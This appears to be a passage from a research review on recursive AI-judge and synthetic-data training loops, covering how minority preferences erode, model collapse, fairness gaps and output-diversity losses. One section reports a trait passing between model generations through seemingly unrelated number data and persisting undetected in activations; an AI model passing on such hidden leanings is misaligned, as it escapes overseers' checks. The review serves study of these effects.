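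An earlier stage, which included human annotators, used uncertainty to decide where to collect more labels. For each human-labeled pair, the pipeline retrieved similar unlabeled pairs, with more retrieved if the reward model had done badly. It retrieved one pair if the model had given the human's choice a probability of 0.95, four at 0.6, and eight if the model had picked the response the human rejected. Kinds of comparison that people dispute would therefore tend to get extra labels. But those labels came from a vote among several language models, so any dissent on an individual pair was still lost.

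Some filters remove verdicts instead of items. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge without human preference labels. A model wrote one good response to the user's prompt and another to a slightly altered prompt, and the researchers treated the second as the worse response. The judge then gave 15 verdicts on each pair, with reasoning. The researchers discarded every verdict that disagreed with the intended ranking, kept one of the rest at random, and dropped the pair only if all 15 disagreed.

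Such a filter discards few pairs. Even a judge that picks the intended answer only 5% of the time will pick it at least once in 15 tries on 54% of pairs. But the filter removes every dissenting verdict, so the next judge trains on unanimous data however divided the last one was. Real disputes are rare in this dataset because one response in each pair answers a different question. Over five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, while its agreement with human judges on MT-Bench, excluding ties, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

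A more recent self-trained judge, described in *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), had no confidence filter. It answered yes or no to a list of criteria for each response, while a copy of the same model graded its reasoning from 0 to 4. That grade was the only reward. The developers discarded only malformed outputs, such as those with a missing verdict. They looked for borderline responses because a judge learns little from easy ones. The judge made eight attempts at each item, and training reinforced the attempts with higher grades than the others, so the judge learned nothing from an item on which all eight got the same grade.

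In this project, disputed items drop out at the evaluation stage. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the reference answer for each criterion was the strict majority vote of physicians, and the main accuracy score excluded ties. A second score, a balanced F1, compared the judge with every individual physician's label, including those in ties. For a Gemma 4 judge, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.5% while F1 fell from 61.0 to 60.5. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and F1 by 0.9. These gaps are only weak evidence that the judges improved mainly where physicians agree, because the two scores are calculated differently.

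The RecurSE project also tried rewarding the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy on a set of difficult, human-checked criteria went from 60.8% to 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%, below the untrained model. (Filtering by consensus can work better when answers are verifiable, as a later section explains.)

A confidence filter does less harm to minorities if developers apply it to each person separately. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) converts a reward model's score for a response into the probability that a particular user would choose it. It keeps a label only if that probability is above a threshold such as 0.8 or below its complement, 0.2, and then retrains on the labels that remain. When people split 60–40 over two responses, the model can assign a high probability to one user choosing A and to another choosing B, so both labels pass the filter.

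This method requires some labels from every user. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it reached 81.0% accuracy with 12 comparisons from each new user, compared with 78.4% for the best competing method. Every training round also includes the original human comparisons, so no round relies only on labels the loop generated.

### When the judge chooses the answers

Selection among candidate answers takes place before there are any pairs to filter. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge keeps the ones it likes best, and the model trains on those. Suppose a model writes an answer of type A 60% of the time and of type B 40% of the time, and a judge that always prefers A keeps two answers out of six. A B answer survives only if fewer than two of the six are A's, so the expected share of B among the kept answers is

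0.4⁶ + ½ × (6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵) = 0.004 + 0.018 ≈ 2.3%.

If the next model reproduces that share, 87% of its sets of six will contain no B. Replacing the judge with one that scores B higher would not help with those prompts, because there would be no B to choose. But when a label is biased, both responses are still stored, so a later team can relabel them.

Experiments on "value dynamics" in July 2026 measured how fast this kind of loop changes a model. The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favor risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on them. The researcher then scored the trait from 0 to 1 on separate prompts. The gambling score was the share of risky choices, and the insecure-code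 score was how insecure the model's answers about its own coding habits were.

Multiplying spread by agreement estimates how much a trait's average among the answers the judge keeps differs from its average among all six candidates for a prompt. Spread is the trait's standard deviation among the six, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. With normally distributed scores, the top two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which may be why the product needs no further correction. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for most of the variation in the actual differences (R² = 0.80).

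That figure covers only the selection step. To predict the effect of training, the researcher assumed that the next model's trait value would equal the average value among the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Predictions of a run's final value using only first-round measurements were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

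Because the prediction is a product, selection stops moving the trait when either factor reaches zero. If all six candidates take the same side, the judge will pick that side whatever it prefers. In one run where the candidates had become nearly identical, adding answers from the original base model restored the spread, and the trait began to move again. In another run, a judge with the opposite preference reversed a trait that had risen almost to the top of the scale. Each result comes from a single experiment.

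The forecasts were off mainly because agreement changed during a run, since it depends on which candidates the judge sees. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this was enough to send some runs up and others down. The experiments covered only two deliberately installed traits, in short loops with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. They show that a judge's selections can steer a model predictably, but they did not measure whether opinions that divide people disappear in the same way.

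### The Alignment Game

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when two curators repeat such selection indefinitely. The Owner, who represents the developer, selects the outputs used to train the next model. The Public, which represents users, then selects among that model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them. The outputs they choose join the data for later rounds.

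Each curator picks one answer from a pool of *K* candidates, with a probability proportional to e^r, where *r* is the curator's reward for that answer. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger pools. If *p*(x) is the model's probability of writing answer *x*, its probability after one selection is *p*(x) × H(x), where

H(x) = E[ K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + Σ e^r(y)) ].

The sum runs over the other K − 1 candidates, and E is the average over random pools. If the weight H is above 1, *x* becomes more common.

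For the 60–40 pair, the reward gap is 0.405, so A beats B 60% of the time. If the model writes A 60% of the time and the pool has two candidates, the weight for A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08, and A's share rises to 65%. Two more rounds bring it to 69% and 74%. With a very large pool, the weight becomes e^r(x) divided by the average of e^r, and A's share rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over the three rounds. Preference training produced the same shares in the previous section, where the model kept becoming its own reference at β = 1 while the labels kept the human split.

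With two curators, the outcome depends on which answers each ranks highest:

- If their favorites are the same, everything else vanishes at an exponential rate. Full agreement between developer and users therefore reduces diversity fastest.
- If their favorites overlap, only the shared ones survive, and anything that just one curator ranks highest disappears.
- If they have no favorites in common, the Owner's favorites survive, and the Public's reward decides which of those remain.

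The surviving answers keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the original model. An answer that neither curator ranks highest is always lost, even if it came close.

The Owner's advantage in the last case seems to depend on how the Public's choices enter the loop. With large pools, the Owner's selection multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r_O) and the Public's multiplies it by e^(r_P), in either order. A loop that passed both selections on in full would therefore settle on the answers with the highest total reward. In the paper's idealized dynamics, however, the model trains directly on the Owner's selection, while the Public's choices only join the dataset. Users whose feedback reaches training in full might have more influence than the theorem implies.

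The paper also proves an impossibility theorem. When the curators' favorites differ at all, no recursive selection process of this kind can have all of these properties:

- **Coverage:** answers that only the Owner ranks highest and answers that only the Public ranks highest both keep some probability.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two curators' rewards leaves the final distribution unchanged.
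- **Independence from the start:** any two initial models that can write every answer lead to the same final distribution.

These theorems assume that both rewards are fixed and continuous, that each model fits the selected data perfectly, and that synthetic data eventually swamps the original human data. Real training violates the second assumption through the smoothing and drift described earlier, which can preserve a rare answer or eliminate it permanently. A steady supply of human data would make the third assumption false. The paper's experiments with points on a plane and with GPT-2 models selected for answer length match the predicted patterns, but they involve much simpler preferences than opinions about chatbot responses.

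The model also gives the whole Public a single reward. If users split 60–40 between A and B, their preferences must be combined into one set of scores before the theory applies, and the 40% who favor B have no curator of their own.

### Several preferences curating together

The outcome is less uniform when different preferences take turns. Falahati (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, covers both arrangements and finds that a group of preferences curating jointly can sustain a stable mixture. The mathematics is in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026). For each selection, the process draws one preference at random, the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, and that preference alone picks the winner. With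 very large pools, the update is

p′(x) = p(x) × [q e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). Each preference mostly reinforces its own favorites. If neither gives much reward to the other's favorites, the first group of answers settles at a share close to *q*, so a population that splits 60–40 would keep a 60–40 mixture.

The paper interprets this mixture as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximizes the product of both sides' gains, each raised to the power of its weight. If α is the share of the first side's answers and q is that side's weight, the gains are proportional to α and 1 − α, and α^q (1 − α)^(1−q) is largest at α = q. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because, in the simplest case, the proportions within each group of answers still depend on the starting model, although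 the split between the two groups no longer does.

How much of the minority answer survives depends on how strongly each side prefers its own answer. In the large-pool formula with q = 0.6, the majority answer, A, settles at 61% if that preference is 19 to 1 and at 70% if it is 3 to 1. If it is 1.5 to 1, the minority answer, B, disappears.

The share of A at which repeated selection settles also depends on the number of candidates. The next table gives this share, assuming each rater always picks an answer from their own side if the pool contains one.

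| Candidates per selection | Raters split 60 to 40 | Raters split 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 62% | 100% |
| Very many | 60% | 95% |

The minority's answer survives only if the minority's share of raters times the number of candidate answers is more than 1. A 40% minority needs at least three candidates, and a 5% minority needs at least 21. With two candidates, the usual format for preference data, and a 40% minority, the majority's answer wins 60% of the time in a pair containing both answers, whether the raters take turns or share one pooled reward. To benefit from a variety of raters, a developer also has to generate enough answers for the rarer raters to find one they like.

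Small minority preferences also fared poorly in experiments with CIFAR-10 images. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and selection kept 2,500, with each preference favoring a different category. Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the categories in the final output, which can be at most 3.32 bits. A single preference left 0.05 bits, two used equally often left 1.58, and five left 2.43. When one of two preferences was used for 40% of the selections, 1.14 bits remained. At 30%, entropy fell to 0.05 bits, the same as with a single preference, although the idealized theory would have given that minority 30% of the images.

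## What has been measured over successive generations

The calculations so far describe how a loop should behave if models learn their labels in simple ways. Researchers have also trained real models in chains, each on the previous model's output, and measured what changed. In most of these experiments the models generate new text or images, whereas a relabeling loop keeps the same items and replaces only their labels. Only two of the experiments below test relabeling over more than a few rounds.

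### Model collapse

Most of this research builds on a 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues. They showed that models trained on their predecessors' output lose rare cases and converge on a narrow range of typical output. Each model slightly overrepresents the most common patterns, so the next model learns from data in which they are already too common.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers still use the term "model collapse" for several different effects. In the most dramatic one, a model's predictions become useless, but often only because the experiment discards all the real data in each generation. In the milder one, the model still writes well but covers fewer kinds of content. This is the effect that matters for minority judgments, and Jarvis and colleagues argue that it would do most harm to communities whose languages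 and views are already rare in training data. They also note that a language passed down a chain of human learners loses distinctions in a similar way but can become easier to learn, so narrowing is not always a defect.

### Chains that change only the labels

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) isolated the effect of labels by keeping the source of the images fixed. They trained an image generator once on real data and used it to produce new images for every generation, so the images always came from the same distribution. Each new classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned.

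On two sets of digit images, the classifiers had to separate digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers colored the digits to create a majority and a minority group, and made one of the two answers more common in the majority group. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% and the gap between the groups' error rates widened, in one set by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, where the classifiers sorted faces by gender, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, though 57% is already close to chance. Training on an equal mix of real and synthetic data made the classifiers much more accurate.

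Digits have right answers, so these declines show mistakes accumulating, not what happens to legitimate minority views. People could reasonably disagree on only one task, rating CelebA faces as attractive or not, and that chain failed at the start. The generator produced far too many faces of one class, so the first classifiers performed near chance and there was nothing for relabeling to erode.

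Wyllie and colleagues also scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. By that measure, accuracy was almost 100% and the groups looked nearly equal, even as the real results got worse. (A later section explains this blind spot.)

In a second set of experiments, the image generators also formed a chain. The minority group's share of the CelebA images eventually fell to zero. On the digits, classifiers that learned from their predecessors ended up 10 to 20 points more accurate than classifiers that kept using the original labeler, because they adapted as the images changed, but they were also considerably less fair to the minority.

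*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*) came closer to a relabeling loop by using the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 25 generations. The first model learned from the true labels, the second from half true and half model-made labels, and each later model only from labels made by the model before it. The labels kept a probability for each of the ten categories, but Zhang sharpened them at temperature 0.1, which turns a 60–40 label into 98.3 to 1.7, so these soft labels were almost argmax labels.

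Accuracy peaked early and then declined. The entropy of the models' predictions fell before accuracy did. In many runs, the models later stopped assigning meaningful probability to some categories and became badly calibrated. Zhang describes these results in words and a graph, without giving the size of the changes.

The order of events fits the earlier calculations for sharpened labels. However, a temperature of 0.1 makes a fall in entropy almost inevitable. Zhang calls the setup a stress test and did not run an unsharpened chain for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relabeling from the effect of sharpening. It also used pictures on which people mostly agree.

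### Entropy as an early warning

Zhang's other experiments, in which models generate new text, provide the measurements behind the idea of silent collapse, a period in which a model's predictions become less varied while its usual test scores stay level or improve. Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on its own continuations of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. In each generation, Zhang measured the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts and its perplexity on real text (lower perplexity is better).

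| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy with 10% real data | Perplexity with 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Over the first two generations, entropy fell by about a quarter while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. Anyone watching only perplexity would have thought training was going well. By generation ten, perplexity had reached 208. With 10% real data in every generation, entropy fell faster at first, then slowly recovered, and perplexity never rose above 34.

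Entropy also falls as predictions improve during ordinary learning, because the model's predictions become less uncertain. The schedule for adding synthetic text makes the early figures harder to interpret. In the TinyStories experiment, described next, synthetic text made up a quarter of the data in generation 1, half in generation 2, three quarters in generation 3 and all of it after that. If the GPT-2 run followed the same schedule, perplexity improved while at least half of the text was real and doubled in the first generation trained only on synthetic text.

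Zhang trained a small model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, in five separate chains. Zhang dated the hidden stage from the generation in which entropy fell below half its starting value, and the visible stage from the generation in which perplexity rose above five times its best value and stayed there. The hidden stage came first in all five chains. Its median start was generation 4, compared with generation 6 for the visible stage, so the median warning was two generations.

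The length of the warning depends on those thresholds. By the same rules, GPT-2's entropy crossed its threshold in generation 4, three generations before its perplexity did in generation 7. But its perplexity in generation 4 was already more than twice its best value. If the perplexity threshold had been set at twice the best value, entropy would have given no advance warning.

Models from later generations were harder to repair. Zhang took models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories chain and briefly retrained them on data that was 0.5% real. Their perplexities were then 64, 57, 92 and 124. Longer retraining with 10% real data brought all four to between 37 and 41. Perplexity on average text doesn't show whether the models could produce the rarer kinds of story again.

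Zhang also proposed a regulator that reduces the share of synthetic text when entropy falls. It multiplies the planned share by the square of the ratio of current to starting entropy, with a floor of 0.2. On TinyStories it prevented collapse, using 27% synthetic text on average. A constant 27% did slightly better, with a final perplexity of 10.94 against the regulator's 11.91 and almost the same entropy. Zhang argues that nobody could have known to choose 27% in advance, and that a regulator could adapt if conditions changed, though the experiment did not test this. But a constant half-and-half mixture, which needs no such foresight, also avoided collapse in every run, with a perplexity of 13.72. The benefit seems to come from keeping real data in the training mix, whether or not entropy is monitored.

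### Effects on minorities

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used professional biographies to study whose content disappears, which average entropy does not show. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so nearly half of the average text was still human.

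After each round, the researchers showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between how often it was right about men and about women, then took the root mean square of these differences as the overall gap. When they continued training the same model on seeded text in each round, the overall gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 percentage points. The model initially identified male nurses correctly 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds this difference had grown to 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favor of men grew from 21 points to 49. Some other gaps shrank, including the one for interior designers.

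Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 over the same rounds, but Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own training text. A model trained on its own increasingly predictable biographies will predict them better. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 42.1% to 32.1%. The fairness gap widened in the first round, when MMLU scores had barely moved, which gives some support to the claim that bias comes first. There is less support for the claim that standard measures miss the later damage, because MMLU scores fell after that round.

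The result also varied with the method. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.82 in the second round and then returned to 13.45. By then the model's MMLU score was at chance level and its accuracy at naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap does not show that the model had recovered. Two chains that restarted from an earlier model in each round ended with gaps of 17.92 and 18.90, so the bias grew even without continual training. But the gap in the first of these chains changed by about four points between consecutive rounds, so small differences mean little.

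The amount of minority content can also hold steady while the content itself changes. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on small mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. A classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, the rare class, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random noise to the generated data, which pushed other items across the boundary into "bag" and scattered the typical bags. Counting the rare class would not have revealed this loss, just as measuring overall proportions does not reveal the drift of sampled labels.

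### Chains in which traits held steady or faded

In other experiments, a bias that entered the loop did not always grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". Each model wrote new text, and the next generation trained on it. Another language model scored the trait's strength out of 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

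When each generation started again from the original model and imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. Some grew, but small changes in the setup could reverse this. One trait grew with 24 initial training examples and 30 or 40 answers passed on per generation, but faded to almost nothing by the sixth generation with 26 initial examples. Passing on more text made traits steadier, and with enough data one lasted 20 generations without growing. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

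The researchers then reran several of the chat cases in which a trait had grown, ten times each with new random seeds. When they reused the first trained model, the lucky trait grew in none of the ten reruns and sycophancy grew in five. When they retrained that first model too, the growth never recurred. Where traits grew in these settings, the writing usually deteriorated, and the models with the strongest lucky trait eventually produced little except emojis.

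Continual DPO was the exception. Each generation started from the previous generation's weights and was trained to prefer that model's answers over the original model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The text usually stayed coherent, though sentences became very short. Restarting from the original model in each generation mostly stopped the growth. In the one configuration where it didn't, the trait stopped rising after the second generation.

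Both results agree with the earlier theory. Imitating sampled text should leave a trait's average level roughly unchanged, in line with what Taori and Hashimoto found for sampled outputs. Continual DPO, by contrast, resembles the case where the trained model becomes the next reference.

These findings are less reassuring for minority judgments, however. Roe and colleagues studied traits that developers would mostly want to remove, so they could treat fading as desirable, but the fading of a view held by 40% of raters would be a loss. The experiments also tracked the average strength of a trait, not the range of views. In the DPO runs, the models' output at first became more varied as the trait grew stronger, so a model's average position can shift a long way without any drop in a general measure of diversity.

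In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait as it faded over ten generations of models. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to name the owl as its favorite animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. Each copy generated the numbers used to train the next. The study builds on earlier findings about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it.

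The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the rate then fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, to 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted in the direction associated with the trait, and found that the tenth generation retained about 57% of the original shift.

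When the researchers removed the default system prompt, a standing instruction that had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal shift was still positive on all 20 test questions. When the researchers added the internal shift of a tenth-generation model to the untrained model, the untrained model mentioned owls about 19% of the time, even without the system prompt.

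So a judge's leaning could in principle reach its successor through labels or explanations that seem unrelated to it, and testing the successor's answers might not reveal it. The evidence is narrow. The researchers chose two of their three starting models because unusually many of their outputs passed the filter, and they trained only a small set of added weights. They also started every generation from the same base model, a condition that earlier studies found important for this kind of transfer. Ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

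### Fast collapse from repeated random draws

Some of the fastest losses of diversity in chains of text generators may come from how the software sets random seeds. *Break Step* had small language models continue passages from Wikipedia and, in each generation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results. It measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM 2 1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations with one way of setting seeds, but stayed at 0.999 with a separate seed for each request.

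The cause is how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, picks tokens. It draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and outputs the token with the highest result. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at each step, which favors the same tokens in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the favored tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same tokens are favored again and appear even more often.

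The experiment separated the effect of sharing draws across requests from the effect of repeating them across generations. The table shows the share of unique four-word sequences after three generations. All values started at 0.98 or higher.

| Random draws | StableLM 2 1.6B | StableLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared across requests, repeated each generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared across requests, new each generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
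| Separate for each request, repeated each generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each request, new each generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination caused the fast loss. Seven models from five families collapsed under it, but all seven kept their diversity with separate, new draws. After three generations, the damage persisted even when the setting was changed. When the researchers gave the collapsed StableLM 2 1.6B model separate seeds, 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

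At least one published study of model collapse used a similar configuration. In its released data for one generation of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, three quarters of the rows were copies of texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. *Break Step* does not establish how much of that study's results the configuration explains, or how many other studies have the same problem.

With separate seeds, five of eight models still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations. The diversity score did not reflect the incoherence, because nonsensical text is rarely repetitive. Most of the results also come from a single chain per setting.

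The effect would be more severe for a judge whose first token is its verdict. If every request in a batch uses the same random numbers, "A" and "B" each get a single draw that applies to the whole batch. Every 60–40 item then gets the same label, with a 60% chance that all are labeled A and a 40% chance that all are labeled B. Sampling then works much like argmax with a randomly chosen threshold, and repeating the seed would keep that threshold for the next generation. This follows from the formula for picking tokens; *Break Step* tested only text generation.

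Repeated draws probably don't explain the TinyStories collapse. Zhang sampled those stories at temperature 0.7, and at that temperature *Break Step* found no difference between repeated and independent draws in the two models it tested. A more likely cause is the temperature itself, which sharpens the distribution in every generation. The chains in *Break Step* that kept their diversity used temperature 1, but they also used repetition penalties, so the comparison is only suggestive.

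### No chain of judges on disputed comparisons

No published experiment appears to have run a chain of preference judges on disputed comparisons and measured how the spread of their verdicts changed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers a single step of such a chain. One "gold-standard" judge labels responses, other judges train on those labels, and the new judges then guide the training of chatbots. The gold-standard judge also evaluates the results, so success means agreement with that judge, whether or not people would have been divided.

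Two loops from the previous section, the iterative self-training by He and colleagues and Self-Taught Evaluators, are closer in form. But both projects tested their judges mainly on pairs with an accepted answer, so a judge that no longer made any minority judgments could still have scored well.

The other chains don't fill the gap either, even when combined. The CIFAR-10 experiment relabeled fixed items, but these were pictures with right answers, and it stored labels in only one way, which was very sharp. Continual DPO involved preferences but no judge, because the newer model's answer always won by design. The biography experiment measured harm to minorities within a profession, but the model wrote new texts, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to the labels on the old ones.

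None of these chains switched to a newer base model for labeling either, although developers often do, so they can't show whether the new model's own preferences would restore some of the views its predecessor had lost. Testing this would require many human votes on each comparison. With 100 votes, the standard error on a 60–40 split is about five percentage points, small enough to tell whether a judge has kept the minority's share at 40% or reduced it to 20%. With the three to five votes per pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the standard error is more than 20 points.

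## Measured losses of output diversity in trained models

Researchers can measure how much variety a model loses in post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot or a judge, without running a full chain of judges. Most of these measurements cover the answers a model writes, not the verdicts it gives. They are still relevant to judging because the next judge may have to choose among those answers, and it can't choose a view that none of them expresses.

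### How researchers measure diversity

Researchers usually measure output diversity by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. The simplest measures capture only differences in wording, by counting the distinct words and short phrases across all the answers and adjusting for length.

To compare meaning, researchers use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar content have embeddings with similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings with the same direction and about 0 for those of unrelated texts. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

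The effective number of answers is easier to interpret. If someone has sorted the answers into categories, it is 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits. An even split between two answers gives 2, a 60–40 split gives 1.96, and a 95–5 split gives 1.22. The Vendi score produces a comparable number without any sorting. It puts the cosine similarities of K answers in a K × K table, divides by K, and computes

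exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λ are the table's eigenvalues. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16.

A fourth measure is based on contradictions between answers. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that the two contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. It is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they neither imply nor contradict one another, and above 1 if contradiction is more probable than implication on average.

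None of these measures counts viewpoints directly. Suppose a model takes side A in 60% of its answers and side B in 40%, always with the same text for each side. If the two texts had a cosine similarity of 0, the embedding distance would be 0.48 and the Vendi score 1.96. But opposing answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. If their similarity is 0.8, the distance falls to 0.10 and the Vendi score to 1.37. A low score can therefore occur when both views are still present, and a high score can come from a model that varies its examples but takes the same side every time.

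### Three training lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four measures to 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. The Think models learn to reason before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics.

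The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Some of the largest losses were on PRISM, a set of prompts on which people's values differ. Embedding distance on these prompts fell by 78% in the Think lineage, which learned from only two AI teachers. The Instruct lineage had more teachers but ended with the same loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think lineage's loss to its having so few teachers, which would not explain the Instruct result.

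| PRISM answers | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vendi score | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Variety of wording | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Variety of wording roughly tripled while the content narrowed, so a check for repeated phrases alone would have suggested that the models had become more diverse. The base model's low score for wording variety may partly reflect a tendency to repeat itself within an answer. The contradiction scores suggest that Think's answers still conflict with one another somewhat more often than they agree, while Instruct's lean toward agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing different positions or just being inconsistent. The contradiction measure is also crude for answers of several hundred words, because it matches sentences by their position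 in the text.

The RL-Zero models changed little in other ways too, which makes their 93% less impressive. They got 50% to 61% right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the final Think and Instruct models. Reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity sharply, as in the Instruct lineage, where that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

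The researchers also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to test whether reasoning narrowed the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points and variety did not return. On PRISM, the distance rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format of its output. The summarization results don't fit this conclusion. Without reasoning, the distance roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, although the summaries also became much worse.

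### Wrong answers removed, correct answers narrowed

A model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. The last column below is the loss of diversity among correct answers divided by the loss among all answers, calculated from their scores for the base and final Instruct models.

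| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
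| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from failed programs. A separate measure of program structure supports this, since Instruct's correct solutions differed from one another as much as the base model's did. On the other five tasks, most of the loss was among correct answers. The paper's summary gives somewhat different percentages, including 38% for MBPP, which seems instead to be the share of the loss due to removed errors.

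The split is approximate because the calculation needs at least two correct answers per prompt. Only 18% of the base model's HumanEval attempts were correct, so its correct answers come mostly from the easier problems, where solutions may be more alike.

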